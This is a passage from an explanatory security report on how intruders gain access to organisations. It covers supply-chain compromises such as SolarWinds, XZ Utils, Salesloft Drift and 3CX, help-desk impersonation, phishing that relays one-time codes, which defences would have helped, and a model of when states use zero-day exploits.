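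Once inside, spies go undetected for much longer than ransomware gangs. Mandiant reported a median dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's arrival and its detection, of 122 days for espionage cases, nine for ransomware and 14 for all cases. This is partly because a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and attackers revealed 44% of the ransomware cases themselves. A spy has no reason to do so, so the victim has to notice the intrusion or hear of it from someone else.

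Long undetected stays also distort the figures on entry routes. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders using an implant called BRICKSTORM went undetected for an average of 393 days, while many companies keep their logs for only 90. In such cases, the record of how the intruders got in is gone by the time anyone looks. Mandiant calculates each route's share only from cases where the route is known, so it leaves these cases out. The best-hidden espionage operations are therefore the most likely to be missing from the evidence on how spies get in.

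### Microsoft's executive email

Averages are of little use in predicting what a capable state will do to a particular target. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of some of the company's senior leaders, security staff and legal staff. The US and British governments identify the group as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

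The intruders got in by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In late November 2023 they guessed the password of an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity. Microsoft said they made few attempts and routed them through home internet connections to avoid attention.

The test account held little of value, but it gave the intruders control of an old test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems. They used that application to create more applications and gave these access to staff mailboxes. Microsoft noticed on 12 January, about seven weeks after the spraying began. In March it added that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code repositories and internal systems.

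The first step needed no software flaw and hardly any money, though the later ones required a good understanding of how Microsoft's permissions worked. The US government also holds the SVR responsible for hiding a back door in SolarWinds software, an elaborate operation that came to light in 2020. The SVR was capable of that kind of operation, but it got into Microsoft by guessing passwords.

### The US government's personnel files

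The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps records on US federal employees and, in 2015, also ran most background checks for security clearances. That year it revealed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, along with the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees. The stolen data included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. US officials suspected China, which denied responsibility.

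In 2016 a congressional committee published a detailed account of the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM learned in March 2014 that an intruder was in its network. It watched the intruder for a while, then shut it out in late May. By then, a second intruder had already logged in, on 7 May, with the credentials of an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. The second intruder installed an implant and kept its access when OPM removed the first. It copied the background-check records that summer, the personnel files in December and the fingerprints in March 2015. OPM did not discover it until April 2015, some 11 months after the login.

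The committee concluded that basic measures, above all requiring a second proof of identity at login, could have delayed the theft or perhaps prevented it. It is not publicly known how the intruder got the contractor's credentials. They may have come from a more advanced operation against KeyPoint, or just from a reused password. At OPM, the intruder needed only a valid login to reach some of the most sensitive files the government had. OPM could cancel the login afterwards, but the stolen files, like copied model weights, could not be taken back, and the fingerprints in them could not be replaced.

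## Getting in through suppliers and shared software

KeyPoint's login worked at OPM because OPM had already decided to trust KeyPoint's staff. Every company makes many decisions like this, such as letting vendors' updates install automatically, building its programs from free components that strangers maintain, and giving online services standing permission to read its data. An attacker who takes over one of these suppliers inherits that trust. The customer's security tools will often let the attacker through because the software or login comes from an approved source.

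Attackers can hide code in a product before its vendor sends out an update, or get it into an open-source component that other programmers build into their own products. They can also break into an online service and steal the keys with which it enters its customers' accounts elsewhere. (Verizon's third-party category, at 48% of breaches, is wider because it includes ordinary flaws in vendors' products. Hardware altered in transit comes later.)

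One break-in at a supplier can give an attacker access to many targets. In the invented example above, the full cost was $400,000 for the supplier route and $225,000 for the phone call. If the same supplier led to ten companies that the attacker wanted, the supplier route would cost closer to $40,000 per company. The real saving would be smaller, because each extra victim increases the chance of discovery.

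### A poisoned update: SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, which large companies and much of the US government used to monitor their networks. The Russian intruders were inside SolarWinds by January 2019, and the company doesn't know how they got in. It thinks the most likely explanations are a zero-day in another firm's product, password guessing and phishing, so one of the best-known state operations may have begun with a guessed password.

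The intruders stole credentials, read staff email and studied the company's build system, which turns programmers' source code into a finished program. In October 2019 they tested whether they could insert code during a build. They then used the method to put an implant called SUNBURST into the Orion versions released between March and June 2020. They never changed the stored source code, so inspecting it would not have revealed the implant.

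SolarWinds signed the finished product as usual. A digital signature uses cryptography to show who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. *Closing the Chain* (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025) notes that SUNBURST was already in the program before signing, so it went out under a genuine SolarWinds signature.

In December 2020, SolarWinds told the US financial regulator that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a compromised version, Krebs on Security (2020) reported. About five months later, the company estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST, the implant in that version. Some customers had downloaded the update without installing it. Others had installed it on servers without internet access, where the implant could not contact its operators, and the intruders ignored most of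 the rest.

SolarWinds had reason to prefer a low number, and it based its estimate on a sample of internet traffic records. But the US government's count was similar, at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek.

The intruders exploited well under 1% of the customers who had received their implant. They probably held back because each further victim's security team might notice them, and a single discovery would end their access everywhere. Most Orion customers also had little that a foreign intelligence service wanted. A customer that found SUNBURST but no sign of further activity could not conclude that its other defences had kept the intruders out.

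### A poisoned component: XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools found on many Linux systems. Anyone can read open-source code and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which ones to accept. XZ's main maintainer was Lasse Collin, who worked on it unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how somebody using the name Jia Tan won his trust.

Jia Tan sent a first, harmless improvement in October 2021 and kept sending more. From April 2022, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and pressed him to hand the project over to someone else. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was a hobby. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the complainers were probably invented to wear him down. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could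 change the code directly, and in March 2023 issued a release for the first time.

The preparations took another year. Google's OSS-Fuzz service looks for bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. Jia Tan became the contact for its reports on XZ, then got it to stop testing a feature that the back door would later use. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an automatic check marked that request as ready to approve because it came from a recognised maintainer. The trust that Jia Tan had earned from Collin therefore helped get a change approved in Google's project too.

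On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added the back door, disguised as sample files for testing the compression tools. Jia Tan put the script that would unpack it only in the release archive, the packaged copy that Linux distributions download, not in the public code that other programmers were more likely to read. Jia Tan and some apparently invented supporters then urged distributions to adopt the new release.

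The back door gave access through OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ, but Debian, Fedora and several other versions of Linux had modified it so that it loaded part of XZ. Only someone with the attacker's private key could use the back door, which let them run commands on an affected server without logging in. Its makers could therefore have chosen a few targets among many machines.

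Freund (2024) discovered the XZ backdoor because it slowed logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, he described logins that used far too much computing power on a development version of Debian. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the first poisoned release. By then, the Linux versions that had adopted it were mostly pre-release versions.

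The plan might have failed even without him. In late February, another programmer proposed a clean-up that would have stopped OpenSSH from loading XZ. The *Timeline* mentions speculation that Jia Tan learned of this and hurried, which could explain the mistakes that made the back door noticeable. Whoever was behind the name had spent more than two years on a route that this unrelated change could have closed. An attacker in that position would be wise to work on several projects at once, though these accounts don't show that this one did.

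### Stolen tokens: Salesloft Drift

Salesloft makes software for sales teams. Many customers had connected its AI chat agent, Drift, to their records in Salesforce, a customer database. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a string of characters that lets one online service act inside another without a password. The customer proves its identity when it sets up the connection, but anyone who holds the token afterwards can usually use it without an identity check.

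Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company stored its code. According to the company's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the intruder then downloaded code, added a guest user, got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain how the intruder had got into the GitHub account.

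From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, without needing a flaw in Salesforce itself. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys, which could be used in another intrusion if they still worked. For this reason, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judge in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the main aim was to collect more credentials. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

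This intruder used its broad access widely, making hundreds of large exports. These were likely to attract attention, but the stolen data would keep its value after the tokens stopped working. *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports a similar, later theft in 2026, in which hackers used leaked credentials from the data platform Qubole to take files, keys and passwords from over a dozen organisations.

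### When one supplier leads to another: 3CX

More than 600,000 organisations use 3CX's software for phone and video calls. In March 2023, security firms began to find malware on its customers' computers. The newsletter Zero Day reported in *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* that Mandiant had traced the breach of 3CX to another company's product.

In November 2021, North Korean hackers signed a malicious version of X_Trader, a program for professional traders, with its maker's certificate and placed it on the maker's website. A 3CX employee downloaded it onto a personal computer the following year. The hackers used it to steal the employee's work credentials, which had administrator rights at 3CX. They then reached the two servers where 3CX built and signed its Windows and Mac programs, and added a back door to the programs. MITRE's *3CX Supply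 Chain Attack* (2025) describes this as the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise leading to another.

X_Trader's maker, Trading Technologies, disputed that description. It had never supplied 3CX, had discontinued X_Trader in April 2020, and counted only 97 people who had downloaded the compromised version. Because Trading Technologies was not a supplier, even a careful review of every 3CX supplier would have missed the danger.

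The hackers were selective about 3CX's customers too. Their first malware collected information about each computer, which helped them choose which ones to go further into. Securelist's *Not just an infostealer*, from the security firm Kaspersky, found infected 3CX programs around the world but the hackers' main implant on fewer than ten machines. Kaspersky could count only the computers it had data on, so the true number may be higher. It said the hackers were especially interested in cryptocurrency companies.

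### Faster attacks in 2026

Several attackers in 2026 controlled their supplier for hours rather than months. On 20 January, customers of the Indian antivirus product eScan received a malicious update for about two hours (The Hacker News, 2026, *eScan Antivirus Update Servers Compromised to Deliver Multi-Stage Malware*). News emerged in October that an attacker had tampered with the backup program AOMEI Backupper several times in short bursts (Arghire, 2026, *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign*).

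The attack with the widest potential reach was on Axios, a free software component that thousands of US companies use in their websites. On 31 March, suspected North Korean hackers controlled a maintainer's account for three hours and sent malicious updates to anyone who downloaded Axios in that time. *North Korean hackers bug software used by thousands of US companies* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported an early count of about 135 compromised devices at roughly 12 companies. The hackers took over an existing maintainer's account instead of spending more than a year becoming a maintainer, as the XZ attacker had.

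The attackers accepted that they would be discovered quickly. Ben Read of the security firm Wiz told Lyngaas that North Korea "isn't worried about its reputation or being eventually identified". In the cost formula, North Korea's expected penalty is close to zero, so it has little reason to avoid easily detected routes. Experts expected the attackers to use the stolen credentials to steal cryptocurrency, which they would keep even after every victim had removed the malware.

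In November, about 2,950 web-hosting servers installed a fake update to the security product cPGuard in little more than an hour, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). The update ran with full rights and copied password files and access keys. The attacker had first probed cPGuard's maker, OPSShield, only about ten hours earlier. The company took this speed as a sign that the attacker had used AI tools. That is plausible, but OPSShield did not yet know how the attacker got the key needed to upload the update, so a key stolen earlier could also explain some of the speed.

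We hear about short, noisy attacks soon after they happen. A quieter operation from 2026 might still be undiscovered, just as SolarWinds customers ran software containing malicious code for months in 2020 before anyone disclosed the breach.

### The arithmetic of many suppliers

Suppose a company has *n* suppliers and each has a probability *p* of being breached in a year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

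1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This is the same formula as for repeated attempts on one target, with suppliers in place of attempts. If each supplier carries an illustrative 1% risk, the overall risk is about 10% with ten suppliers and about 87% with 200. Halving either the number of suppliers to 100 or each supplier's risk would reduce the 87% to about 63%.

Suppliers' risks aren't independent, partly because suppliers rely on the same products. Suppose half of each supplier's 1% risk came from a single event, such as a flaw in a cloud service they all use, that would breach all 200 together. The chance of at least one breach would fall to about 64%, but there would also be a 0.5% chance of 200 breaches in the same year, which is practically impossible under the simple formula. A company that had planned for one or two failed suppliers would be badly unprepared.

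Breaches can also spread between suppliers, since passwords stolen through one may give an intruder access to another, as the Drift intruder seems to have hoped. If *p* is each supplier's chance of being breached from outside the group, this spreading leaves the 87% unchanged, because one supplier still has to be breached first, but it increases the number breached afterwards. The X_Trader case is different because the danger came from outside 3CX's own list of suppliers, and connections of that kind raise *p*.

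The formula also assumes that every supplier is equally easy to breach. If the risks differ but still average 1%, the chance of at least one breach is higher than 87%. An attacker targeting a particular customer will look for its weakest supplier and may keep trying, so an average from past breaches can understate the risk.

A breached supplier does not always give the attacker a way into the customer. The software company Elastic used Drift, but found that its Salesforce data was unaffected and only one email account had been exposed. If one in 20 supplier breaches gave the attacker useful access, the yearly risk per supplier would fall from 1% to 0.05%, and the yearly risk across 200 suppliers would fall from 87% to just under 10%.

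That one in 20 would be much too low for some customers. The SolarWinds intruders chose which customers to pursue, and went further at fewer than one in 100 of those that had downloaded the poisoned update. A frontier AI developer among them would presumably have been at far greater risk than an ordinary retailer. The risk also depends on what the supplier can reach. A token for a developer's sales records gives no direct access to model weights, but a poisoned component on the servers that hold the weights might.

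### Which defences would have worked

The table gives a rough judgement of what the usual technical defences would have done in these four cases.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Salesloft Drift | 3CX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signatures | No help | No help | Not relevant | No help |
| Rebuilding the software and comparing | Probably a stop | No help if built from the poisoned archive | Not relevant | Probably a stop at 3CX |
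| Short-lived tokens | Not relevant | Not relevant | Less time to steal | Not relevant |
| Narrow permissions | Less damage | Less damage | Less damage | Less damage |

Signatures protect a file from tampering only after the supplier has signed it. SolarWinds and 3CX signed programs that already contained the attackers' code, and the XZ attacker was the maintainer who issued the release. The eScan case is less clear. The Hacker News cites Kaspersky's finding that the malware had an invalid signature, which a strict check would have rejected. Infosecurity Magazine's *eScan Antivirus Supply Chain Breach Delivers Signed Malware* reports that the attackers allegedly used a compromised eScan certificate. If so, the same check might have let the malware through.

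A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code gets exactly the same program. Independent builders can then compare their results, and a program altered during one build will differ from the others. SolarWinds has since adopted a version of this, building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. Intruders would now have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection. Customers usually can't run this check themselves, because commercial vendors seldom share their source code. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) adds that the comparison won't reveal tampering if every builder uses the same compromised compiler, the program that translates source code into something a computer can run.

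Everyone who built from the poisoned XZ archive in the same way could have got the same poisoned result. Comparing the archive with the public code would have revealed an extra script, but release archives normally contain such files. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes separating the stages of a build so that the stage that produces the program cannot read test files. This would have kept the back door out, although an attacker who knew of the rule might have hidden the code somewhere else.

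Lins and colleagues also consider measures aimed at people, such as requiring a second person to approve changes and checking the identity of anyone who becomes a maintainer. A second reviewer might have overlooked the XZ test files, which were not readable code, and a patient attacker could have created a fake reviewer too. They also suggest paying maintainers properly. A maintainer with time and money is harder to wear down or bribe, and they point out that bribery may be cheaper for an attacker than building up a false identity.

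Larsen and colleagues recommend time limits on Salesforce sessions because the Drift intruder could use stolen tokens for ten days. But the intruder had also taken refresh tokens, which a service uses to obtain new tokens when the old ones expire. Shorter token lifetimes would have achieved little unless the refresh tokens also expired quickly or worked only from Drift's own servers.

Narrow permissions would have limited the damage in every case. If Orion servers had been able to contact only approved addresses, SUNBURST could not have reached its operators. A server that accepted remote logins only from the company's own network would have been harder to enter through XZ. At 3CX, one employee's credentials should not have given access to the machines that built its product. With Drift, the intruder could read the Google email accounts that customers had connected to it, but no others at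 the same companies.

Hamer and colleagues reach a similar result. They studied 106 reports on SolarWinds, XZ and Log4j, an accidental flaw in a widely used open-source component, and compared the attackers' techniques with 73 measures from ten security frameworks. Role-based access control, which gives each account only the rights its job requires, ranked in the top three, along with system monitoring and control of the traffic entering and leaving a network. The ranking comes from matching written accounts with lists of measures, so it doesn't prove that any of them would have worked. A company that adopted all 73 would still have gaps, because every framework lacked some measures, including support to keep open-source projects sustainable, which Collin had needed in 2022.

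## Deceiving employees and help desks

An attacker can sometimes get an employee's login by asking for it. Companies have to issue new passwords to people who forget theirs, and they let staff connect new devices and approve new programs. An attacker who convincingly poses as an employee, or as the IT department, can use these procedures without finding any flaw in the software.

### Why account recovery is a weak point

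An employee normally logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app. If someone calls the help desk to say they have lost the phone, staff have to check the caller's identity another way, and might ask for a date of birth, a staff number or a manager's name. Outsiders can often find these details online or in data from earlier breaches, so an attacker who calls the help desk may be able to get into an account even if its normal login is strong.

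Stricter questions also turn away genuine callers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a help desk gets 10,000 genuine requests a year and ten from impostors. Its checks catch nine of the impostors and miss one, but they also block 2% of the genuine requests, or 200. About 96% of the callers it refuses are then colleagues who can't get on with their work, so the staff will be under pressure to relax the checks.

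Scattered Spider, a loosely organised criminal group, is known for this kind of call. According to an advisory that the FBI and CISA (2023) issued with foreign partners and updated in July 2025, its members pose as employees and persuade help desks to reset a password and move the employee's second proof of identity to a device the group controls. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes a case in which attackers changed an account's password within a few minutes and later reset the second proof. After both resets, the attacker can log in normally and the employee is locked out.

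Many large companies pay another firm to run their help desk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which published the same advisory, says Scattered Spider targets these contracted desks as well as the companies. A contractor's agent is less likely than an in-house one to recognise a caller's voice, and may be expected to end calls quickly.

### MGM Resorts and Marks and Spencer

In September 2023, intruders disrupted the casino and hotel company MGM Resorts. The company did not explain in its filing to investors how they got in (MGM Resorts, 2023), but the popular account is that one of them phoned the help desk and posed as an employee. The trade publication Hotel Dive called the incident an "alleged social engineering attack", meaning one that relies on deceiving people.

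In its filing, MGM said it shut down systems to contain the intrusion and estimated that the disruption cost it about $100 million in earnings. The intruders took some customers' names, contact details and driver's licence numbers and, for a smaller group, Social Security and passport numbers.

The evidence that attackers deceived an outsourced help desk is better for another casino company, Caesars Entertainment, which disclosed a breach at about the same time. Duo reports that Caesars said attackers got in by deceiving an outside IT support vendor. Accounts often confuse the two casinos' breaches, but only Caesars has publicly blamed a vendor.

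The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) has said more than MGM. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee in July 2025 that intruders got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). He said they posed as a particular person and had that person's details, rather than simply asking for a password change. M&S noticed them two days later, he said.

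Norman also said the point of entry partly involved a third party, but he did not name it or mention a help desk. An academic at King's College London thought the attackers had probably persuaded a contractor's support desk to reset an administrator's password. That fits what Norman said, but it is an outsider's view and M&S has not confirmed it.

M&S estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. Norman said the company had trebled its security staff to 80 over two or three years and used a second proof of identity at login. But about 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on its systems, and an attacker needed to deceive only one of them. Old, closely connected systems then made it harder to confine the intruders. M&S shut down many of its own systems as a defence, which added to the cost of the attack.

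### The Salesforce calls of 2025

Callers can also pose as the help desk. From October 2024, a criminal group phoned companies' customer support staff, claimed to be from IT and said it needed to close a support ticket. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) reports that these calls led to the theft of customer records from the companies' Salesforce instances.

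Salesforce lets customers connect other programs to their data, as many had done with Drift. The caller talked an employee through approving a connection to a program that belonged to the attackers. It was often a modified version of Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for moving large amounts of data. In some cases the attackers named it "My Ticket Portal" to match the caller's story, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025).

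Once the employee approved the program, Salesforce gave it an OAuth token like the ones later stolen from Drift. The program could then copy data, and its activity could look like a trusted service's. The FBI warns that changing passwords or requiring a second proof of identity does not stop an approved program. The employee had already passed those checks and was using a genuine Salesforce page.

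Salesforce told Fortune (2025) that nothing indicated a flaw in its service. That is probably right in the narrow sense, since the program did what the customer had authorised. But Google recommends that customers let only a few administrators approve new connections. This makes the deception much harder, because an ordinary employee fooled by a caller cannot approve the connection.

Google published its warning about the group on 4 June 2025, but knowing how the attack worked evidently did not protect all of its own employees. That same month, intruders used a similar method to take data from one of Google's Salesforce databases. The database held mostly public contact details for small and medium-sized businesses, and Google cut off the intruders' access after a short time.

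Victims could discover a theft late. Some received a ransom demand only months afterward, and Google suspects that the callers had passed the data to a second group. But another victim noticed when the intruder had copied only about 10% of the data.

### False recruiters and fake conferences

States use similar deceptions. In a long-running campaign called Operation Dream Job, members of the North Korean hacking group Lazarus pose as recruiters for well-known companies. SC Media's *DPRK’s Lazarus Group exploits Windows zero-day in backdoor campaign* describes approaches through LinkedIn and direct messages, mostly to people in defence and aerospace. The false recruiter asks the target to download a document with job details.

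Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security firm, exposed a new wave in August 2026 against defence organisations in Europe, India and Brazil. The attackers used doctored PDF software to install their malware, and they also exploited a Windows zero-day, which was still unpatched until the week of the disclosure. The operation therefore combined one of the cheapest ways to reach a person with one of the more expensive kinds of tool. (North Korea also gets its own people hired at foreign companies, which a later section covers.)

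Paganini (2026), in *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*, reports that Google was tracking three groups with suspected links to Russia that targeted researchers and academics, along with diplomats, government officials and defence staff. The groups abused legitimate login features instead of breaking them. Scientists often get genuine messages from strangers about conferences and jobs, so a rule against answering strangers would be hard to keep.

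### How a fake login page defeats one-time codes

A one-time code expires quickly, often after half a minute, so a thief can't use an old one. It doesn't protect an employee who types it into a fake page while an attacker is waiting to enter it on the real site.

Cloudflare (2022), an internet services company, described how attackers targeted its staff. An employee followed a link in a text message to a copy of the company's login page and entered a password, which the page immediately sent to the attacker. The attacker could enter it on the real page, which at many companies would then ask for a code. The employee would type the code into the fake page, and the attacker could use it to log in before it expired.

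A hardware key, a small device that the employee plugs into a computer or holds against a phone, blocks this relay. When the employee registers the key with a website, it creates a secret that it will use only for that site's address. At each login, the key uses the secret to answer a fresh challenge from the site. A copy of the page has a different address, so the key won't produce an answer that the attacker could pass on, even if the employee doesn't notice the wrong address. Passkeys work similarly, but usually keep the secret on a phone or computer.

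### Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022

In the summer of 2022, one campaign hit more than 130 organisations by sending messages like these to their staff, according to SecurityWeek. Two of them, Cloudflare and the communications company Twilio, published detailed accounts in August, and Twilio later updated its *Incident Report* (2022) with the results of its investigation.

| | Cloudflare | Twilio |
|---|---|---|
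| Text messages | More than 100, to staff and their families | Hundreds, to current and former staff |
| Staff who entered their passwords | Three | Some (no number given) |
| When the company noticed | Within minutes, on 20 July | 4 August, after messages that began in mid-July |
| Hardware keys | Required for every application | Issued to all staff afterwards |
| Result | The attackers' logins failed | The attackers reached data on 209 customers |

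This comparison is close to an experiment on hardware keys, but the companies differed in other ways. Cloudflare's staff reported the messages almost immediately, and its security team blocked the fake site on company devices within about three minutes, while Twilio took weeks to notice. Cloudflare also sells some of the security products it credits, and Twilio did not explain exactly what second proof of identity it had required.

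Cloudflare's login records are the strongest evidence that security keys stopped the login attempts there. They show that the attackers entered correct passwords but failed because they had no key. The comparison with Twilio mainly helps us judge what might have happened if the attackers had got in, since Twilio's attackers used their stolen logins to reach internal administration tools.

The harm also spread to companies and people who depended on Twilio's employees. Okta, which provides login services, used Twilio to deliver some of its customers' codes by text message. According to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, Twilio told Okta on 8 August that the intruders had accessed data relevant to Okta. The attackers also added their own devices to the accounts of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for generating codes.

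### What training and AI change

Cloudflare trains every employee to report anything suspicious, and more than 90% of the reports turn out to be harmless. This worked about as well as a company could hope on 20 July, but of the at least 76 employees who received a message, three entered their passwords. Cloudflare didn't finish resetting those passwords until about 48 minutes after the first messages went out, and an attacker with a valid code would have needed only seconds to log in.

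As with suppliers, the risk grows with numbers. If each of 76 employees independently has a 4% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least one will be is over 95%. Training that halved the individual risk to 2% would lower that chance only to about 78%. To get it below 10%, the company would need fewer than about one employee in 700 to fall for the message, and the attacker could respond by sending more messages. Training is more useful for getting early warnings, since one employee who reports the message can protect the rest.

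AI could make deception cheaper by writing the messages or imitating a voice. In the earlier invented example, a phone call had a full cost of $225,000, of which only $60,000 was money and time. Making the call free would save the intelligence service about a quarter, because the other $165,000 reflects the risk of being exposed and identified. A higher success rate could matter more. If one call in three works, each success costs $675,000. Free calls would reduce that to $495,000, while raising the success rate to one in two would reduce it to $450,000. A criminal who worries less about being identified would gain more from free calls.

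Attackers were doing well without synthetic voices in early 2026. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extortion group that targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain, typically using hired callers. The callers phoned employees' personal mobiles, where company security tools could not detect the call, and relayed passwords and codes, as Cloudflare's attackers had tried to do. Poor wording may not have been what limited attackers, as Verizon's data also suggested for email.

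Callers' stories have also become more convincing. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a group that first sends a vague email about an invoice, with no link or harmful attachment for a filter to catch. The email is meant to worry the recipient and make them more likely to believe a later call from "IT security". PYMNTS's *Hackers Spoof IT Helpdesk Numbers to Steal Enterprise Cloud Data* reports a variation from August 2026 in which the help desk's own number appears on the employee's phone. That would reassure an employee who has learned to check the number, so hanging up and calling the help desk back is a better check.

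### What hardware keys leave open

People lose hardware keys, so a company that requires them still needs a way to replace them. An attacker who persuades the help desk to register a new key, or to accept a code for the day, doesn't need to get past the old one. Giving each employee a spare key reduces the number of replacement requests. For the rest, the company can ask a manager to confirm the employee's identity on a video call or have the employee come to an office. Both take longer than answering questions by phone, and a remote worker may lose a day.

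Attackers can exploit a company's move to stronger logins. BlackFile's callers told employees that they had to switch to passkeys, which explained why they were being sent to a new page and why security alerts might appear. Once in, the attackers registered their own device so they could return without another call. A company making this switch should therefore watch closely for newly registered devices.

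Hardware keys also protect the login more than what follows it. After a successful login, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that saves the user from logging in again on every page. BlackFile's attackers reused such cookies to copy files from Microsoft's online storage. A hardware key would have stopped the fake page from capturing the cookie. But it would not stop malware on the employee's computer from copying a cookie after a genuine login, or an employee from approving a malicious program, as in the Salesforce calls. Shorter sessions and limits on which devices can use them would help with the first problem, and restricting who may approve programs would help with the second.

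Attacks through contractors may be the hardest to prevent because the company doesn't manage the contractors' staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Warns of New Threat Group Targeting BPOs and Helpdesks* reports that one group targeted several dozen large companies, mainly through the outside firms that handle their support. The group used live chat to send support staff to fake login pages. An analyst quoted by SC Media pointed out that an agent at such a firm often works for several clients, so deceiving one agent can give an attacker a way into all of them.

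An AI developer could give all its researchers hardware keys and still be exposed if an outside help-desk agent can reset their accounts. It could bar outside agents from resetting any account with access to model weights and have its own security staff handle those requests in person. Few employees need such accounts, so this would delay far fewer people than a strict company-wide rule.

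## Why states save zero-days and how long they last

An intelligence service that can get into a target's systems by phoning a help desk can save its zero-day exploits for later. Both saving and using an exploit are risky, because the software's maker may fix the flaw before the service uses it, and a victim may notice the exploit and report it.

### A model of when to use an exploit

Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this choice into a small mathematical model in 2014. Each year, the owner of an exploit sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use the exploit or keep it. The owner doesn't know what future years will bring, only how often high and low stakes tend to come up. The model uses these quantities:

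- *s*, the stakes this year
- *T*, the threshold, or the lowest stakes at which the owner will use the exploit
- *G(T)*, the average gain when the owner does use it
- *P*, exploit persistence, the probability that an exploit left unused still works next year
- *S*, exploit stealth, the probability that an exploit used now still works next year
- *w*, the discount, or what a gain of 1 next year is worth today
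- *V*, the value of owning the exploit

If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner gains *G(T)* and still has a working exploit next year with probability *S*. If they don't, the owner gains nothing this year but keeps the exploit with probability *P*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Collecting the terms that contain *V* gives

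V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, and with *w* at 0.9. Suppose *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4, so using the exploit halves its chance of surviving the year. With a threshold of 3, the owner uses it on four rolls out of six and gains 4.5 on average each time. The top of the fraction is then 3, the bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and the exploit is worth 5.77.

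| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best policy is to wait for a roll of 3 or higher before using the exploit. Under this policy, one exploit in 11 stops working before such a roll comes up, so its owner never uses it.

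The equation also implies that the exploit is worth using only if the stakes are at least *w(P − S)V*. Here this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08. A roll of 2 falls just short, so thresholds of 2 and 3 are worth almost the same. This minimum is a version of the exposure cost described earlier. *P − S* is the extra chance of losing the exploit by using it, and *wV* is what the exploit would have been worth afterwards.

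### When waiting pays

An exploit that is likely to keep working while unused is worth saving for something important. In the die game, if stealth stays at half of persistence (*P*), the best threshold rises from 1 when *P* is 0.4 to 2 at 0.6, 3 at 0.8 and 4 at 1.0.

Stealth has the opposite effect. With *P* fixed at 0.8, the owner should wait for a 3 if *S* is 0.4, wait for a 2 if it is 0.6, and use the exploit on every roll if it is 0.8. When *S* equals *P*, using the exploit adds no risk, so there is no reason to save it. There is also little reason to save an exploit if the owner learns that a patch is due next month. *P* then falls almost to zero and *S* can't be much lower, so the owner might as well use the exploit on anything worth having.

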